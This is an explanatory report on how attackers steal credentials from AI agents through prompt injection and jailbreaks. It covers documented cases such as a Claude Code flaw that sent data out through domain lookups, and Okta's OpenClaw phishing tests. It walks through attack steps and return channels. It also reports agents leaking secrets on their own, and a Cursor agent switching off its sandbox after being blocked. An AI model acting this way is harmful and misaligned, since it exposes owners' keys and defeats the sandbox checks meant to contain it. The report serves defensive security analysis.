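# Credential theft from AI agents through prompt injection and jailbreaks: attack classes and documented cases

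## Agents, their credentials and the two ways of manipulating them

Credential theft from AI agents is a cyberattack that manipulates a language model instead of breaking into a computer directly. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. To do its work, it often needs credentials, the secrets that grant access: passwords, API keys (which let one program use another company's service), SSH keys (which open remote servers), session cookies and access tokens. An attacker who can get text in front of the model may be able to make it read such a secret and send it out, through prompt injection or a jailbreak. Prompt injection makes the model follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user gave. A jailbreak gets the model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse.

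### How an agent works

A language model on its own turns one text input into one text output, while an agent keeps state over many turns, carries out plans and changes its surroundings through tools (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). The agent gets these abilities from the software around the model, called the harness. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the harness provides file access, shell execution, permission checks, memory loading and the loop that chains actions together.

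In that loop, the harness first assembles a context containing the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness checks the request against its permissions, runs it and appends the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in the company's coding agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

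To open a file or a network connection, the model has to write a request, which the harness carries out with whatever rights it has. On a developer's laptop, these are often the developer's own rights. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can help with anything a person can do from the command line. That includes opening the files where people keep their keys.

Tool results also stay in the context. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally. At round *k*, the model uses the context *c*ₖ₋₁ to choose whether to stop or to call a tool with some arguments. If it calls a tool, the tool returns an observation, and the new context *c*ₖ is *c*ₖ₋₁ with that turn appended. This rule never removes anything, so if the first observation contains a planted instruction (the attacker's text, placed where the agent will read it), the model rereads that instruction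 before every later decision.

Wen and colleagues measured how the timing of a planted instruction affects its success on AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents handle simulated emails, bank accounts and similar services. No defence was switched on. In tasks of four rounds, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal) was 60.53% when the instruction entered in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and zero in the fourth. Part of this decline comes from the set-up, since text that arrives with the last result has hardly any later decisions to influence, but shorter tasks show the same ordering.

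### Where credentials sit

An agent on a developer's machine works among secrets that people put there for other programs. The usual places are these:

| Location | What it usually holds | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables: named values that the operating system hands to running programs | API keys, database passwords | Use a paid service at the owner's expense and read the data behind it; read or alter a database that accepts outside connections |
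| Configuration files, such as a project's .env file or the settings of a cloud provider's command-line tool | Cloud keys, database passwords, tokens for publishing software packages | Copy stored data, start servers, or publish a tampered release in the owner's name, as far as the key's permissions reach |
| Key folders | SSH private keys | Log in to the owner's servers and change code in the owner's name, unless a passphrase protects the key |
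| Browser sessions | Session cookies | Enter accounts in which the user has already logged in, often without a password or second factor, until the session ends |
| Password stores | Passwords for many accounts, in encrypted form while the store is locked | Log in wherever a password alone suffices; use the email account to reset further passwords |
| Workflow secrets, which a code-hosting platform hands to a repository workflow (an automated job that runs when an event occurs, such as a new pull request, a proposed change to the code) | Repository tokens, deployment and publishing keys | Change the code, publish releases or reach live systems |

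The damage from a stolen credential depends heavily on its scope and lifespan. Many API and SSH keys work from any computer until somebody revokes them, so a thief can use them weeks after the agent's session has closed. A token that a platform issues for a single workflow run may expire when the job ends, but a long-lived publishing key in the same job remains valid. Keys in environment variables are easy to overlook. Programs normally pass these variables to the programs they start, so a shell command run by the agent can often read the keys that the harness started with.

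With browser agents, the attacker may not need the session cookie, because the agent already acts inside the logged-in session. But passwords are still at risk. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on web agents in which a single malicious trigger in a page's code could collect login credentials from many platforms.

For most tasks the model doesn't need to see any of these values. It can edit a program without knowing the database password that the program uses when it is tested. But once a secret enters the context as a tool result, it is ordinary text, and any tool that sends text out can become the return channel, the path the secret takes from the agent to the attacker.

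### Why instructions and data run together

Older software had a related problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types database code into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot interpret the input as a command. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) gives an older example from the telephone network. Callers could once manipulate the switches by whistling down the line, because voices and control signals shared a channel. In the 1980s a new signalling system moved the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

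A language model has no obvious point at which to separate instructions from data. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers label parts of the context as "system", "user" or "tool output" and train models to give those labels weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data among the field's open research problems and adds "if attainable".

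In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models use the labels that mark the source of a text. They placed identical passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then took 200 real conversations, put the users' messages under the label for tool output and ran the probe on four open-weight models. If the models had relied on the labels, the probability that the probe assigned to "user" should have fallen to about zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88%. The models were inferring the source of a text largely from its style.

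Ye and colleagues also tested whether injections could make an agent leak a secrets file. The agent had a shell and a local .env file, and was asked to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload the file. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against every model but one, where they succeeded in 26%. A variant built to exploit the models' confusion about who is speaking succeeded in 56–70%. In a further 1,000 attempts with a fixed command, the success rate rose from 2% when the probe rated the command least like a user's to 70% when it rated the command most like a user's. The attacked models were OpenAI's from 2025, and the probes covered no model above 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the newest systems. The gap between the ordinary and tailored attacks is the more durable result. It suggests that a model can resist familiar injections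 by recognising them, without having learned to tell who is speaking.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a stronger claim, namely that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model. They start from a standard result about telling two sources apart. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common and produce internal representations with distributions *P* and *Q*, the best possible classifier errs with probability

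½ (1 − TV(*P*, *Q*)),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Any overlap therefore leaves some error. For single words the overlap is plain, because "the" enters the model as the same vector whether the operator or an attacker wrote it. For the representations deeper in the model, which also reflect position and surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, and this is the step on which the application to real models rests. The probe measurements make the assumption plausible.

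The theorem is also narrower than its headline suggests. It concerns models whose decisions about tools and refusals should stay the same when someone re-encodes the same content, so it does not cover a planted instruction in plain words, which adds new content. The theorem's list of exemptions is still relevant to that case. It includes systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

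David C reaches a similar practical view without a theorem. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers a language model inherently confusable and advises designers to limit the harm this can cause.

### Injection and jailbreak in everyday cases

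Chhabra and colleagues distinguish two forms of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the end user, who types the injected text into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker owns or supplies outside material that the agent reads while working, and the user is usually a victim.

In one example of direct injection, a shop has instructed its support chatbot to discuss only deliveries. A customer sends a message disguised as new instructions from the shop, and the chatbot reveals internal records. David C illustrates indirect injection with a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One applicant has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to approve the application. The applicant never had access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter did nothing unusual.

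In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user gets the model to do something it should refuse. For example, somebody asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the model refuses. The person returns with an invented justification and gets the answer. The person was entitled to ask the chatbot questions and no outsider's text was involved, but the model should have kept refusing. A rough test for telling the two attacks apart is whether the action would have been acceptable if the user had really wanted it. Forwarding a document would have been, so a stranger who gets the model to do it has used an injection. Breaking into the neighbour's account would be wrong whoever asked, so getting the model to help with it is a jailbreak.

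Papers do not use the two terms consistently. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks, which disguise a malicious prompt as a harmless one, from injections, which disguise user input as a system-level instruction. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as an injection if the user's text is made to look like it comes from a more privileged source. The two categories overlap most in direct attacks, where the user is the attacker in both.

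One attack can combine indirect prompt injection with a jailbreak. Suppose an agent sorts someone's inbox, and a stranger's email contains an instruction to reply with a password from an older message. Getting the agent to treat the stranger's text as an order is indirect prompt injection. The model may still refuse, because its training discourages it from giving passwords to strangers, so the email also includes a jailbreak, in this case a false reason why sharing the password is allowed. An attacker who can already give the agent orders needs only the jailbreak.

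### Where the idea came from

Prompt injection came to light in 2022 in GPT-3, the OpenAI model on which many companies were then building text services. The security firm Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it privately reported the problem to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. The name spread in September, when the software developer Simon Willison proposed it, though he later credited the term to a social-media post of 13 May 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) compared the attack to SQL injection and hoped for an interface that would accept instructions and data separately. By April 2023 he thought such an interface would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current architectures.

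In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested simple handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. They tried "goal hijacking", which meant making the model print a text of the attacker's choice, and "prompt leaking", which meant making it reveal the operator's instructions. Goal hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts when the target text was hostile and in 70% when it was harmless, while prompt leaking succeeded in at most 23.6%. The strongest of the five GPT-3 versions was also the easiest to hijack, and the weakest was hijacked in only 13.8% of attempts. All the attacks were direct injections against models without tools, and the only secret they could expose was the prompt.

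*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve and so doesn't need to talk to the model directly. Such attacks exploit the connections that companies had begun to build between models and search engines, documents and email. The researchers demonstrated them on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They argued that letting a model process untrusted text is comparable to letting a computer run untrusted code. Their list of threats included users' credentials as a target. They also thought it possible to attack a personal assistant by sending it an email with instructions to look up private data and send the data out by email.

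## What counts as such an attack and how one proceeds

If the private data in Greshake and colleagues' email example is a password, the attack meets three conditions that together define credential theft through a manipulated model:

1. An attacker supplies text that reaches the model.
2. The model acts on that text.
3. As a result, a credential leaves the control of its owner.

The first condition covers both planted instructions and messages the attacker types. The second is met only if, without the text, the model would not have read the secret or sent it out. The third needs a rule for model providers, because when an agent runs on a cloud-hosted model, the harness sends the context to the provider at every turn, along with any password in it. Owners have usually accepted this, so in this report a credential leaves its owner's control only when somebody the owner has not authorised can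 read or use it. A cautious company may still replace a password that has reached a provider's logs.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, give a formal version of the first two conditions. At step *t*, the model draws its next action from a probability distribution π(· | *H*ₜ), where *H*ₜ is the context so far. The attacker cannot touch the user's task or the model, but can alter an observation. This produces a different context, *H*′ₜ₊₁, from which the same model may draw a different action. The attack succeeds if

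Φ(τ) = 1,

where τ is the whole sequence of actions and Φ is a test that returns 1 when the agent has carried out the attacker's task. For credential theft, the natural test is whether the attacker can now read the credential. Experiments often settle for less. As He and colleagues note, evaluators check whether the agent made the necessary tool calls and inspect the final state of the environment where they can. A reported theft may therefore mean that the agent sent the request, with nobody checking that a working key arrived.

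Their paper also contains an awkward case for the second condition. A user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, and an attacker who can edit the file adds an item. When the agent carries out that item, it is doing what the user asked. They leave such cases out of the scope of their defence because the user has authorised the file to determine the action completely. Whether this is prompt injection is debatable, since the user did, in a sense, give the instruction. But if the added item makes the agent send away a key, all three conditions hold, and the result for the key's owner is the same either way.

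### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also expose credentials when nobody is attacking them. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) described one such case from the network-security company NordLayer in November 2026. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find a configuration file, so it collected all the environment variables on the machine and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the leaked secrets included production passwords and tokens for human-resources systems. The headline calls this a confession, but a model's account of its own past actions can be wrong, so a log of its tool calls would be better evidence. Either way, the case does not meet the first condition, because no attacker supplied any text.

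Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes a slower kind of leak, which the security company Apiiro found in Claude Code. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a shell command. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password or token in it, to a settings file inside the project folder. The secret becomes public if somebody later uploads the folder to GitHub.

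Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this settings file in 103,617 repositories (project folders with their history of changes). It found 2,539 secrets in them, including an administrator's cloud key at a database vendor and the owner password of a medical-records database. Cybernews gives the number of affected repositories as 1,994 in one place and 1,105 in another, so between 1% and 2% were affected.

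Anthropic and Apiiro disagree about how the files got there. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the harness automatically sets Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore the file, so people must have created and uploaded these copies by hand. Apiiro answers that the rule stays on the developer's own machine and isn't copied to other computers with the project, and that it has no effect on a file somebody has already added. Apiiro also found Claude listed as co-author of the change to the settings file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories. This makes a purely human mistake seem unlikely, although a person may have told the agent to upload everything.

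The security company Lakera searched roughly 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and found the same file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three of the files, in 30 packages, contained live credentials. That is about one file in 13, a much higher share than Apiiro found, but the sample is small and the two companies may have counted different things as secrets. Such counts depend heavily on the detection method, because common scanners search for the typical format of an API key and often miss an ordinary password in the middle of a command.

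Agents can also publish private material while trying to be helpful. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a problem that Glow Labs found and named PixelLeak. Developers had asked agents to show that a change to a user interface worked. GitHub accepts images for a pull request only through the browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some of them put the screenshots in public repositories. Glow Labs found more than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations, including customer billing records. It reproduced the behaviour in a test project, where Claude Code created a public repository for two screenshots from a private one. Most of the images did not show credentials, but an agent that will publish a billing screen to finish a task could also publish a screen that shows a key.

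These leaks are part of a larger trend. The security company GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. Commits with an AI co-author were twice as likely to contain a secret. The assistants may not have caused the difference, since people who use them may also work faster, have less experience or build more programs that need keys.

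The distinction matters for defence because a model that ignored every planted instruction would still save passwords in settings files and post screenshots in public. An attacker who finds a working key in a public repository does not need to manipulate an agent.

### When a script takes the files

In other cases, an attacker steals credentials through the software around the model rather than through the model itself. One example is SneakPeek, a flaw that Noma Labs found in the desktop version of Claude Code, which displays HTML files (web pages) in a preview pane. According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, an attacker could hide a script in an HTML file that looked like an ordinary test report. When the victim downloaded the project and asked Claude Code to review the report, the pane displayed it. The protection against scripts did not work for files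 above a certain size, because the software handled them differently. The script could then read SSH keys, cloud keys and publishing tokens and send them to the attacker's server without a further permission prompt.

Anthropic rated SneakPeek 8.7 out of 10 for severity. After the researchers got around the first patch, Anthropic released a fuller fix in version 1.30096.1. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates the fix to August 2026.

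Under the definition, SneakPeek is an ordinary software flaw in an AI product. The model only opened the file, and training it to recognise planted instructions would not have helped, because the attack worked without any. Code editors had the same kind of flaw before they had agents. Trail of Bits' *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* (2023) describes serious flaws in two Microsoft extensions for VS Code. Each allowed an attacker to steal all of a user's local files. With one of them, a malicious website could take SSH keys while the extension ran in the background.

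EMBRACE, a set of flaws found by Forever Security, is more mixed. The name covers the built-in browsers of five coding tools. The vendors had loosened these browsers so that an agent could preview a local project or read an open page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* gives the outcomes:

| Product | Outcome in the researchers' test | Who or what the attack deceived | State of the fix |
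|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page led the agent to run a command on the computer | The model, and the developer who approved the command | Fixed on 1 October 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | A page showed a false address above a fake sign-in form | The person at the screen; the agent's list of tabs also showed the false address | Fixed on 13 October 2026, in version 1.1.29 |
| Claude Desktop | A local file read the rest of the disk | The browser's file protection | Not among the two flaws still open on 29 October 2026 |
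| OpenAI's Codex | A local file read the rest of the disk | The browser, which had no such protection | No fix as of 29 October 2026 |
| VS Code | A local file read the rest of the disk | The browser's file protection | No fix as of 29 October 2026 |

Only the Cursor attack clearly meets the second condition. The agent read a command on the page that was hidden from the developer and asked to run it, and the developer approved it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox, which limits what a command can access, blocked the attempt. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The command only opened the calculator, so nothing was stolen in the test, but a real attacker could have launched any program with the developer's permissions. The attack depends on the model and does not work every time.

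The Copilot flaw comes closer to phishing, the use of a fake page to collect passwords. If a person types a password into the form, the attack meets the third condition but not the second. If an agent with access to the password fills in the form because it treats the false address as genuine, the attack meets all three. In the three attacks on local files, a script did the reading and sending, and the assistant's role was to offer the developer a link to the file.

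A flaw in Claude Code fits the definition even less. Tego AI (2026) reported that starting the tool in a prepared repository can add a file from outside the project to the first request to the model, before the model has produced anything. The request normally goes to Anthropic, not to the attacker, so the flaw alone meets neither the second nor the third condition. Anthropic had fixed the same kind of flaw twice in other parts of the product but closed this report without a fix.

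Anthropic's reason was that the user had already accepted a prompt to trust the project folder, and that accepting it grants the project broad rights. Anthropic and Microsoft both cited such a prompt when they declined Forever Security's reports, although Anthropic accepted a report that Noma filed a day after Forever's. The dispute is about how much accepting the prompt can authorise. Tego AI objects that the user must answer before seeing anything the project does. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that everybody accepts the prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise. If he is right, the prompt makes users responsible but does little to protect them.

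### The four steps

An attack that meets all three conditions has four steps: the attacker's text enters the context, it redirects the model, the agent reads the secret, and the secret leaves through a return channel. CVE-2025-55284, a flaw in Claude Code that Anthropic fixed in June 2025, illustrates all four. Its finder describes it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*.

To get in, the attacker must place text where the agent will read it. In the demonstration, the text was in a source-code file that the user had asked Claude Code to analyse. A web search, a pull request or a connected outside tool could also have delivered it. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer, but the agent must open the material. In a direct attack this step is trivial, because the attacker types the message.

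In the second step, the model departs from its task. Claude at first refused when the planted text contained a direct request for the secrets file, but it complied after the researcher disguised the request's purpose. So this attack combined prompt injection with something like a jailbreak.

He et al. divide redirection into two kinds. In a control-flow attack, the agent has to use a tool that the user's task does not require, such as a payment tool when the task is only to summarise emails. In a data-flow attack, the agent uses the tools the task requires, and the attacker changes only what goes into them. For example, an agent asked to publish a summary of a document could publish the attacker's text. A harness can stop many control-flow attacks by withholding unnecessary tools, but it cannot stop data-flow attacks this way because the task needs the tool. A coding agent that has to post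 public comments is exposed to data-flow attacks because a comment meant for a code review can also contain a key.

The third step is reading the secret, which depends more on the harness's permissions than on the model's judgement. Claude Code's file-reading tool never required approval inside the project folder, where developers often keep a file of keys. Shell commands normally did require approval, but the harness ran those on an approved list without it. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the vulnerability to that list being too broad. The researcher could get API keys from the project's secrets file and from environment variables. The secret doesn't always have to pass through the model, because a program the model starts can pass data to another program, so a filter that checks the model's output for keys can miss the theft.

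The last step of the attack contacted an outside server using a command on the approved list. The user never saw a permission request. If the harness had required approval for that command, a careful developer could have stopped the theft even after the first three steps had succeeded.

A demonstration against Google's coding tool Antigravity, which Willison recorded in 2025 under the tag "lethal-trifecta", followed the same sequence. The security company PromptArmor planted hidden text in an online integration guide. Google's model Gemini read the guide and collected credentials and code from the user's project. As a return channel, it used a second agent with a browser, which sent the data out by visiting a malicious site.

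### Types of return channel

The simplest return channel is a request to an outside server. The agent opens a web address, calls an online service or sends an email, and includes the secret in the request or message. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that loading an image is enough, because the image request can carry data. A link can do the same once the user clicks it. Such channels are hard to list completely because features meant for display or convenience may also send data.

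Permitting only approved sites narrows this channel, but attackers can still use it if they control part of an approved site. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes a flaw in which Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, for the tool's page fetcher. The agent could therefore contact an attacker's repository there without a permission prompt. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163.

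The attack on CVE-2025-55284 sent out stolen data through a domain name lookup. Before a computer can contact a named server, it queries the domain name system for the server's numeric address. Queries for names within a domain eventually reach a server that the domain's owner can run, so if an agent looks up a name that contains a stolen key, the owner receives the key. A rule that blocks only web traffic would not catch this, because no web page has to load and no file has to be uploaded. The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June, in version 1.0.4. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 and adds that Anthropic has since forced old versions to update.

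An agent can leak a secret without contacting the attacker by posting it in a public comment that the attacker can read, as repository agents did in the attack called Comment and Control. Blocking unknown servers does not prevent this, because the traffic goes to the code-hosting platform, which the agent needs for its work. Pull requests can serve the same purpose. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's official connector for agents in which a stranger's public issue (a posted bug report or request) could lead the agent to read private repositories and reveal their contents in a pull request.

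An attacker can steal credentials through an agent's own connection to its model by changing the model's address. The harness sends the context to that address at every turn, so everything in the context reaches the attacker's server. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* traces the risk to project settings that any contributor to a repository can edit and that teammates inherit. According to The Machine Herald's summary of that research (2026), redirected requests included the developer's Anthropic API key in readable form, and the theft required no action from the user. In July 2026, Tego AI still described redirection through a project's settings as known behaviour.

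In Check Point's case, the harness attached the key to the request without any action by the model, so by the three conditions this is a configuration flaw. The channel becomes part of a manipulation attack if planted text gets an agent to change the address where requests are sent, or to read more secrets into a context that is already going to the wrong server.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it away. The idea is useful to non-specialists because they can apply it by checking what an agent can do, without predicting how an attack will be worded.

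A single tool can provide all three capabilities. An email account holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and can send replies. GitHub's connector also provided all three. Willison is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, because it encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. Each supplier can check its own product, but only the user knows which tools are used together.

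CVE-2025-55284 shows how easily someone can overlook one of the three capabilities. A developer who used Claude Code on a downloaded project could see that it had access to private files and to a stranger's code. The third capability, sending data out, was much less visible because it came from network commands that the harness's developers had considered too harmless to need approval.

Credential theft requires access to private data almost by definition, since an agent cannot leak a key it cannot reach. Without that access, a planted instruction could still make the agent delete files or publish false information, but the trifecta does not cover those attacks.

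An attack requires untrusted content, if the term includes everything an attacker can put in front of the model. This content can be a web page or an email in an indirect injection, or the user's own message in a direct attack, which a developer may not think of as untrusted. A support chatbot that holds a database password but reads no outside documents therefore still has this part of the trifecta if anyone can talk to it. Removing untrusted content prevents attacks on the model but not accidental leaks like those in Apiiro's and Glow Labs' reports, which did not need it.

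External communication also has to include any path to a place that the attacker can read, not just an unrestricted internet connection. A credential cannot leave its owner's control without such a path. Comment and Control did not need an unrestricted connection, and neither does a chatbot that prints a password in its reply to the attacker. An agent could also do serious harm with a credential without sending it anywhere, for example by logging in to a server and deleting data, but the owner would still have the only copy of the key.

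So all three parts are necessary for this kind of theft, provided that the last two are defined this broadly. They are not sufficient, because the model may ignore the planted text or the harness may refuse the tool call. The agent that Ye and colleagues tested had all three, and ordinary injections still almost always failed against most of the models. Willison's statement that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent is therefore too strong as a general claim. When all three are present, the rate of theft depends on the model, the harness and the attacker's skill.

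Willison lists cases in 14 products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Grok. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. This is understandable, because an assistant that cannot see private data or read outside text is much less useful. But the model remains as easy to redirect as before, so the attack works again once another route is open.

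### How small probabilities add up

A made-up example shows why repetition matters. Suppose that an attacker's text has already entered the context. The model follows it with probability 0.2. If it does, the agent succeeds in reading the secret with probability 0.9, and if it has the secret, it gets it out with probability 0.5. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

*p* = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09.

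The figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular product. Each probability is conditional on the success of the earlier steps, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent.

Now suppose that the attacker makes 50 attempts. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.09)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99.

An attack that fails 91 times in 100 will almost certainly work if the attacker repeats it enough times. Planted text is easy to repeat because one web page may reach many agents and one agent may read many pages.

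However, independence between attempts is a strong assumption, because whether a return channel is open may depend on how the computer is set up, which does not change from one attempt to the next. Suppose that half of all computers have an open channel and the other half do not. The average chance per attempt is still 9%, but each attempt now succeeds with probability 0.18 on a computer with an open channel and always fails on the others. Fifty attempts are nearly certain to work on a computer with an open channel, so the chance of at least one theft from a randomly chosen computer is about 50%. In the extreme case, where 9% of computers always leak the secret and the rest never do, the chance after 50 attempts is 9%, the same as after one.

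Fixed differences between targets always lower the result below 99% in this way if the average stays the same. Learning raises it, because an attacker who discovers why an attempt failed can write a better one, as the finder of CVE-2025-55284 did after Claude's first refusals. He and colleagues think it is realistic to assume that an outside attacker cannot watch the victim's agent at work, which limits such learning. But anyone can buy access to a popular agent and practice on their own copy.

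If the 50 attempts target 50 different developers, the average number of thefts is 50 × 0.09 = 4.5, whether or not the attempts are independent. This may be the more relevant figure for a criminal who wants some working keys and doesn't care whose they are.

The example also shows the difference between making a step less likely and removing it. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the redirections that would otherwise succeed. The chance that the model follows the text falls from 0.2 to 0.01, and *p* falls to 0.0045. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is then about 20% after 50 attempts and 99% after 1,000. Willison criticizes products that claim to catch 95% of attacks for the same reason, and considers that rate a failing grade in web security. Still, the attacker now needs about twenty times as many attempts on average, which may be enough to protect a target of little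 value.

If the agent cannot reach the key, the second factor is zero, and so is the product, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes. Closing every return channel also makes the third factor zero, but closing only one may change little if others remain open. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic closed the route through domain name lookups in June 2025, but Hugging Face remained pre-approved until version 2.1.163.

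## Attacks by someone who can give the agent orders

An attacker who controls the channel an agent takes orders from can type instructions directly instead of hiding them in a web page or file. They may have taken over the account the owner uses to message the agent, or found a chat interface the owner left open to the internet. Malware on the owner's computer can also give orders by starting an agent in the owner's name.

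Much of the evidence on hijacked accounts and open interfaces concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant launched in November 2025. Users control it through messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and it can read files and run commands on their computers.

### Why the agent cannot recognise its owner

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw handles a user's message. A program on the user's computer, called the gateway, assembles a context from the chat history, the permitted tools and any skills (installable packages of instructions that extend an agent), then calls the model. Software at this point can check which account sent the message, but a thief using the owner's account will pass the check.

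The model can't make up for this, because it chooses its next action from the context alone. If the thief types what the owner might have typed, the context is the same, so the model is as likely to take any given action as it would be for the owner. Training can't teach the model to distinguish identical contexts. A thief may write in an odd style or make an unusual request, but owners do that too.

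An impostor who has no access to the owner's account is easier to catch than a thief who is using it, because the impostor's account identifier differs from the owner's. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers interacted with OpenClaw agents for two weeks, often as attackers, by email and on the group-chat service Discord. One agent detected a person posing as its owner in an existing channel but accepted the impostor in a new one. The harness could have compared account identifiers in every channel without relying on the model's judgement.

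OpenClaw's *Security trust model* accepts this limit. It advises owners to decide first who can message the agent and then what the agent can do, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority over those tools. By default, a single owner's agent runs commands on the computer without asking for approval, which the document describes as intentional. Under these rules, the agent is working as designed even when it obeys a thief who is using the owner's account.

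When an attacker can give the agent orders, refusal training is the only check left inside the model. It teaches the model to refuse based on what someone asks for and how they ask, so it is most useful against requests that would be wrong from anyone. A request to see an access token is harder to judge when it appears to come from the token's owner, who may have a good reason to ask.

### The Okta experiment

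Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested how OpenClaw agents handle secrets. Both work for Okta, which sells identity-management software. In their main test, the owner had given OpenClaw full access to a computer, including Apple's password store (Keychain), and regularly controlled the agent over Telegram. Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had already taken over the Telegram account, so the test did not measure how hard that would be. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

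Testers playing the attacker tried to get an OAuth token, which lets a program use an account without its password. They presented their request as a security precaution, and the agent agreed to display the token in a window on the owner's computer, where a person on Telegram could not see it. The agent later sent a screenshot containing the token to the Telegram chat. By then it had no record of displaying the token, because whoever controls the agent can also clear its conversation and alter its memory. The model therefore judged each request using a history that the attacker could edit. A filter that searched only outgoing text for tokens would have missed the screenshot.

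Kirk later told IT Brew, in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, that it is critical to work "long and slow" when tricking an agent. In the main test, this meant spreading the theft over several requests. Kirk and Daly found that agents built on Claude often noticed repeated attempts to cross a line and remained cautious for the rest of the chat. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context but refused to write code that would expose them. A failed attempt can therefore make the next one less likely to succeed, until the attacker starts a new conversation.

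Patience was not always necessary. In another test, the agent was asked for a test Gmail account's refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. The agent posted the token in Telegram, then immediately warned that this was a security risk and the user should revoke the token. An attacker using a hijacked Telegram account would have received both the token and the warning.

The other tests also gave mixed results. An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a Wi-Fi password from Keychain and sent it to an attacker over Telegram. Keychain did not block this because the user had earlier given permanent approval for certain items. Another agent became so suspicious that it refused to explain how a session token was stored. It changed its answer when the testers pointed out that the storage method was public information.

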